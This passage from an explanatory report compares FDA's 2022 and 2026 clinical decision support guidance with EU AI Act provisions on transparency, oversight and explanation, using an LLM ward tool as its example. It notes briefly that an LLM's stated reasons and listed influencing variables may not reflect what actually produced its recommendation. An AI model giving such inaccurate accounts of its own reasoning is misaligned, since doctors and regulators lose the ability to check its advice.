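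In the examples that pass, FDA expects the professional to have "sufficient time and training" to assess the guidelines or studies, which is the main assumption behind the fourth criterion. FDA does not consider this realistic in urgent situations, where automation bias increases, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the criterion and remains a device. Examples include sepsis alarms and software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours. Deoras added that some predictions of harm within 24 hours could still pass, and that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device.

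The FDA sets no minimum time for a review. Planted errors lowered the scores of the trained physicians in Pakistan even though they had no emergency to deal with.

### What changed in 2026

The 2022 guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), was stricter about urgent decisions and single recommendations.

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-critical decisions | Fail the third criterion, and the same reasoning informs the fourth | Count only under the fourth criterion |
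| A single recommendation | Fails the third criterion | Still fails, but FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Amount of information | – | Developers should avoid overload and show the most relevant information first |

In its 2022 guidance, FDA argued that people accept a single answer more readily than one from a list. The 2026 version omits this argument. The evidence for it was mixed, since the radiologists studied by Spitzer and colleagues, if anything, followed wrong diagnoses more often when those diagnoses headed a list. The 2022 guidance also faced pressure to change from critics who, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), argued that some of its conditions had no basis in the statute and held back useful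 software.

The new exception has a weakness. FDA's examples include software that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". If an LLM wrongly rates a blood clot as highly improbable, it will show the doctor only pneumonia, and she won't see the list that might have reminded her of the clot when she needs it.

### Four provisions of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, calls a system's developer the provider and the hospital that uses it the deployer. The Act classes a medical device that contains AI as high-risk if an independent organisation, called a notified body, has to assess it before sale. EU medical device law generally requires this assessment for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, however good the software's explanations are.

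In the copy of the Act held by AGORA, an archive of AI laws, Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions covering its accuracy, known risks and the human oversight it needs. The article does not prescribe a type of explanation, such as a heat map or written reasons.

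Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, the people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. Awareness alone may not prevent errors, since the medical students whose answers got worse after they used a chatbot knew that it had influenced them.

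Article 11 requires technical documentation, and Annex IV lists its contents, including the system's general logic, main design choices, training data, test results and an assessment of the oversight measures. This documentation goes to authorities and notified bodies, which audit the system. A doctor on a ward would not normally see it.

Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it applies to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. The full wording, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, requires the deployer to explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A patient whom triage software puts at the back of the queue could use this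 right if she believes the decision harmed her health. The right does not extend to a patient whose doctor followed an AI's treatment recommendation, because Annex III does not list treatment recommendations.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed most of these rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

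| Provision | Whom it mainly serves | Applies to uses listed in Annex III from | Applies to medical devices from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Auditors | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 13 | Users | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 14 | Users | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | Affected persons | 2 August 2026 | Not covered, unless Annex III lists the use |

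The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not Article 86 itself. It is therefore doubtful whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 before December 2027.

The Act's high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market before the dates when Articles 11, 13 and 14 take effect only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law, such as the law on medical devices, already gives equal protection, and it can limit all three articles in those cases.

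The Omnibus also weakened the duty in Article 4, which already applies. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support that knowledge, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### One tool under both sets of rules

Suppose a company sells an LLM tool to doctors on general hospital wards. The tool reads a patient's notes, test results and written X-ray reports, then recommends one treatment and gives a paragraph of reasons with links to guidelines. The woman with the knee replacement is now stable on one of these wards. The tool recommends amoxicillin for pneumonia and cites a real guideline. It doesn't mention her surgery or her penicillin allergy, which is recorded only in an old discharge letter.

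In the United States, the tool could meet the first two criteria because it reads reports rather than images. It fails the third because it gives a single recommendation, but FDA's examples of software it would not regulate include a tool that recommends a specific antibiotic. If several treatments were reasonable, the company would have to list them. To meet the fourth criterion, the company would have to describe the tool's purpose, data and testing, make its sources available, and report missing information for each patient. Using the tool for stable patients would help because their treatment is seldom urgent. Deoras confirmed that LLM software can meet this criterion if it lets users review its recommendations independently to a sufficient degree. The company could then sell the tool without FDA reviewing it as a device.

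Whether the tool's written reasons are enough depends on whether the "basis" of a recommendation means its medical grounds or what actually produced it. A doctor can review the medical grounds by reading the notes and the guideline, but an LLM's reasons may not reveal what produced the recommendation, as the hint tests showed. The FDA seems to want some of both. It rejects one example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, partly because the doctor cannot see which variables most influenced the recommendation. An LLM can always list such variables, but the list may be wrong.

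In the EU, the company would need an assessment by a notified body. Once the postponed rules apply, it would also have to prepare technical documentation, write instructions for hospitals and design the tool for human oversight. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The woman would have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

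Compliance with either set of rules would not show that her doctor can detect the wrong recommendation. FDA's advice on missing data could help with the allergy. If the allergy field in her record is blank, the tool should report this, and the doctor would probably ask her about allergies. But if someone once entered "no known allergies", the tool would have no missing data to report. The advice is less likely to help with the clot, because the surgery is in the notes but the tool gave it no weight.

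A direct test would give ward doctors a set of the tool's recommendations, some of them wrong, with the reasons and citations the tool actually produces. The doctors would decide before and after seeing each recommendation, in the time they would have on a ward, and the company would report how often they kept a right answer when the tool was wrong (RSR). Regulators in both legal systems could use such a result, though neither system requires this particular test. FDA can ask for usability tests when it doubts that software meets the fourth criterion, and Annex IV already requires an assessment of oversight measures. European authorities have the stronger case for demanding the test, because Article 14 calls for effective oversight.

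### Should the clinician be responsible for the check?

The doctor who prescribes amoxicillin is answerable for it, so it is reasonable for her to know what the recommendation is based on and to be free to reject it. She can also do things the tool cannot, such as find out which risks the patient is willing to take. And a patient can contest a treatment only if someone can tell her why she received it. These arguments would justify giving doctors the AI's reasons and the final decision even if doctors often failed to catch its errors.

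They do not justify treating the doctor's check as a substitute for other safeguards. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economic researcher Johannes Walter complains that too many people see human oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying about the AI. His objection applies more strongly to the American rules, because a product can fall outside device regulation altogether if the doctor is able to check its advice. DocNotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026), a blog post on the new guidance, calls FDA's principle sound but warns that the quality of explanations will vary and automation bias is real.

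FDA's guidance encourages citations. The dermatologists who used CORA had to judge every cited passage, which is close to the independent review that the fourth criterion describes. Even so, they usually gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

The American test works better for simpler software. A doctor who sees a warning that two drugs interact, with a link to the official label, can confirm it in a minute, and full device regulation would add cost for little benefit. An LLM that recommends treatments for any patient on a ward can make errors that take an hour with the record to find. Both can pass the test, because the FDA looks at whether the professional has the information and roughly enough time to review a recommendation, but doesn't measure how often the review succeeds.

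Neither FDA's guidance nor these articles of the AI Act settle who pays when a doctor follows a wrong recommendation and a patient is harmed, but they could still affect the dispute that follows. The company could point to the reasons, citations and warnings it supplied, and the doctor would have to explain why she missed the error. If the company were also required to publish how often doctors caught such errors in tests, she could use the results to show whether she should have been expected to catch it.
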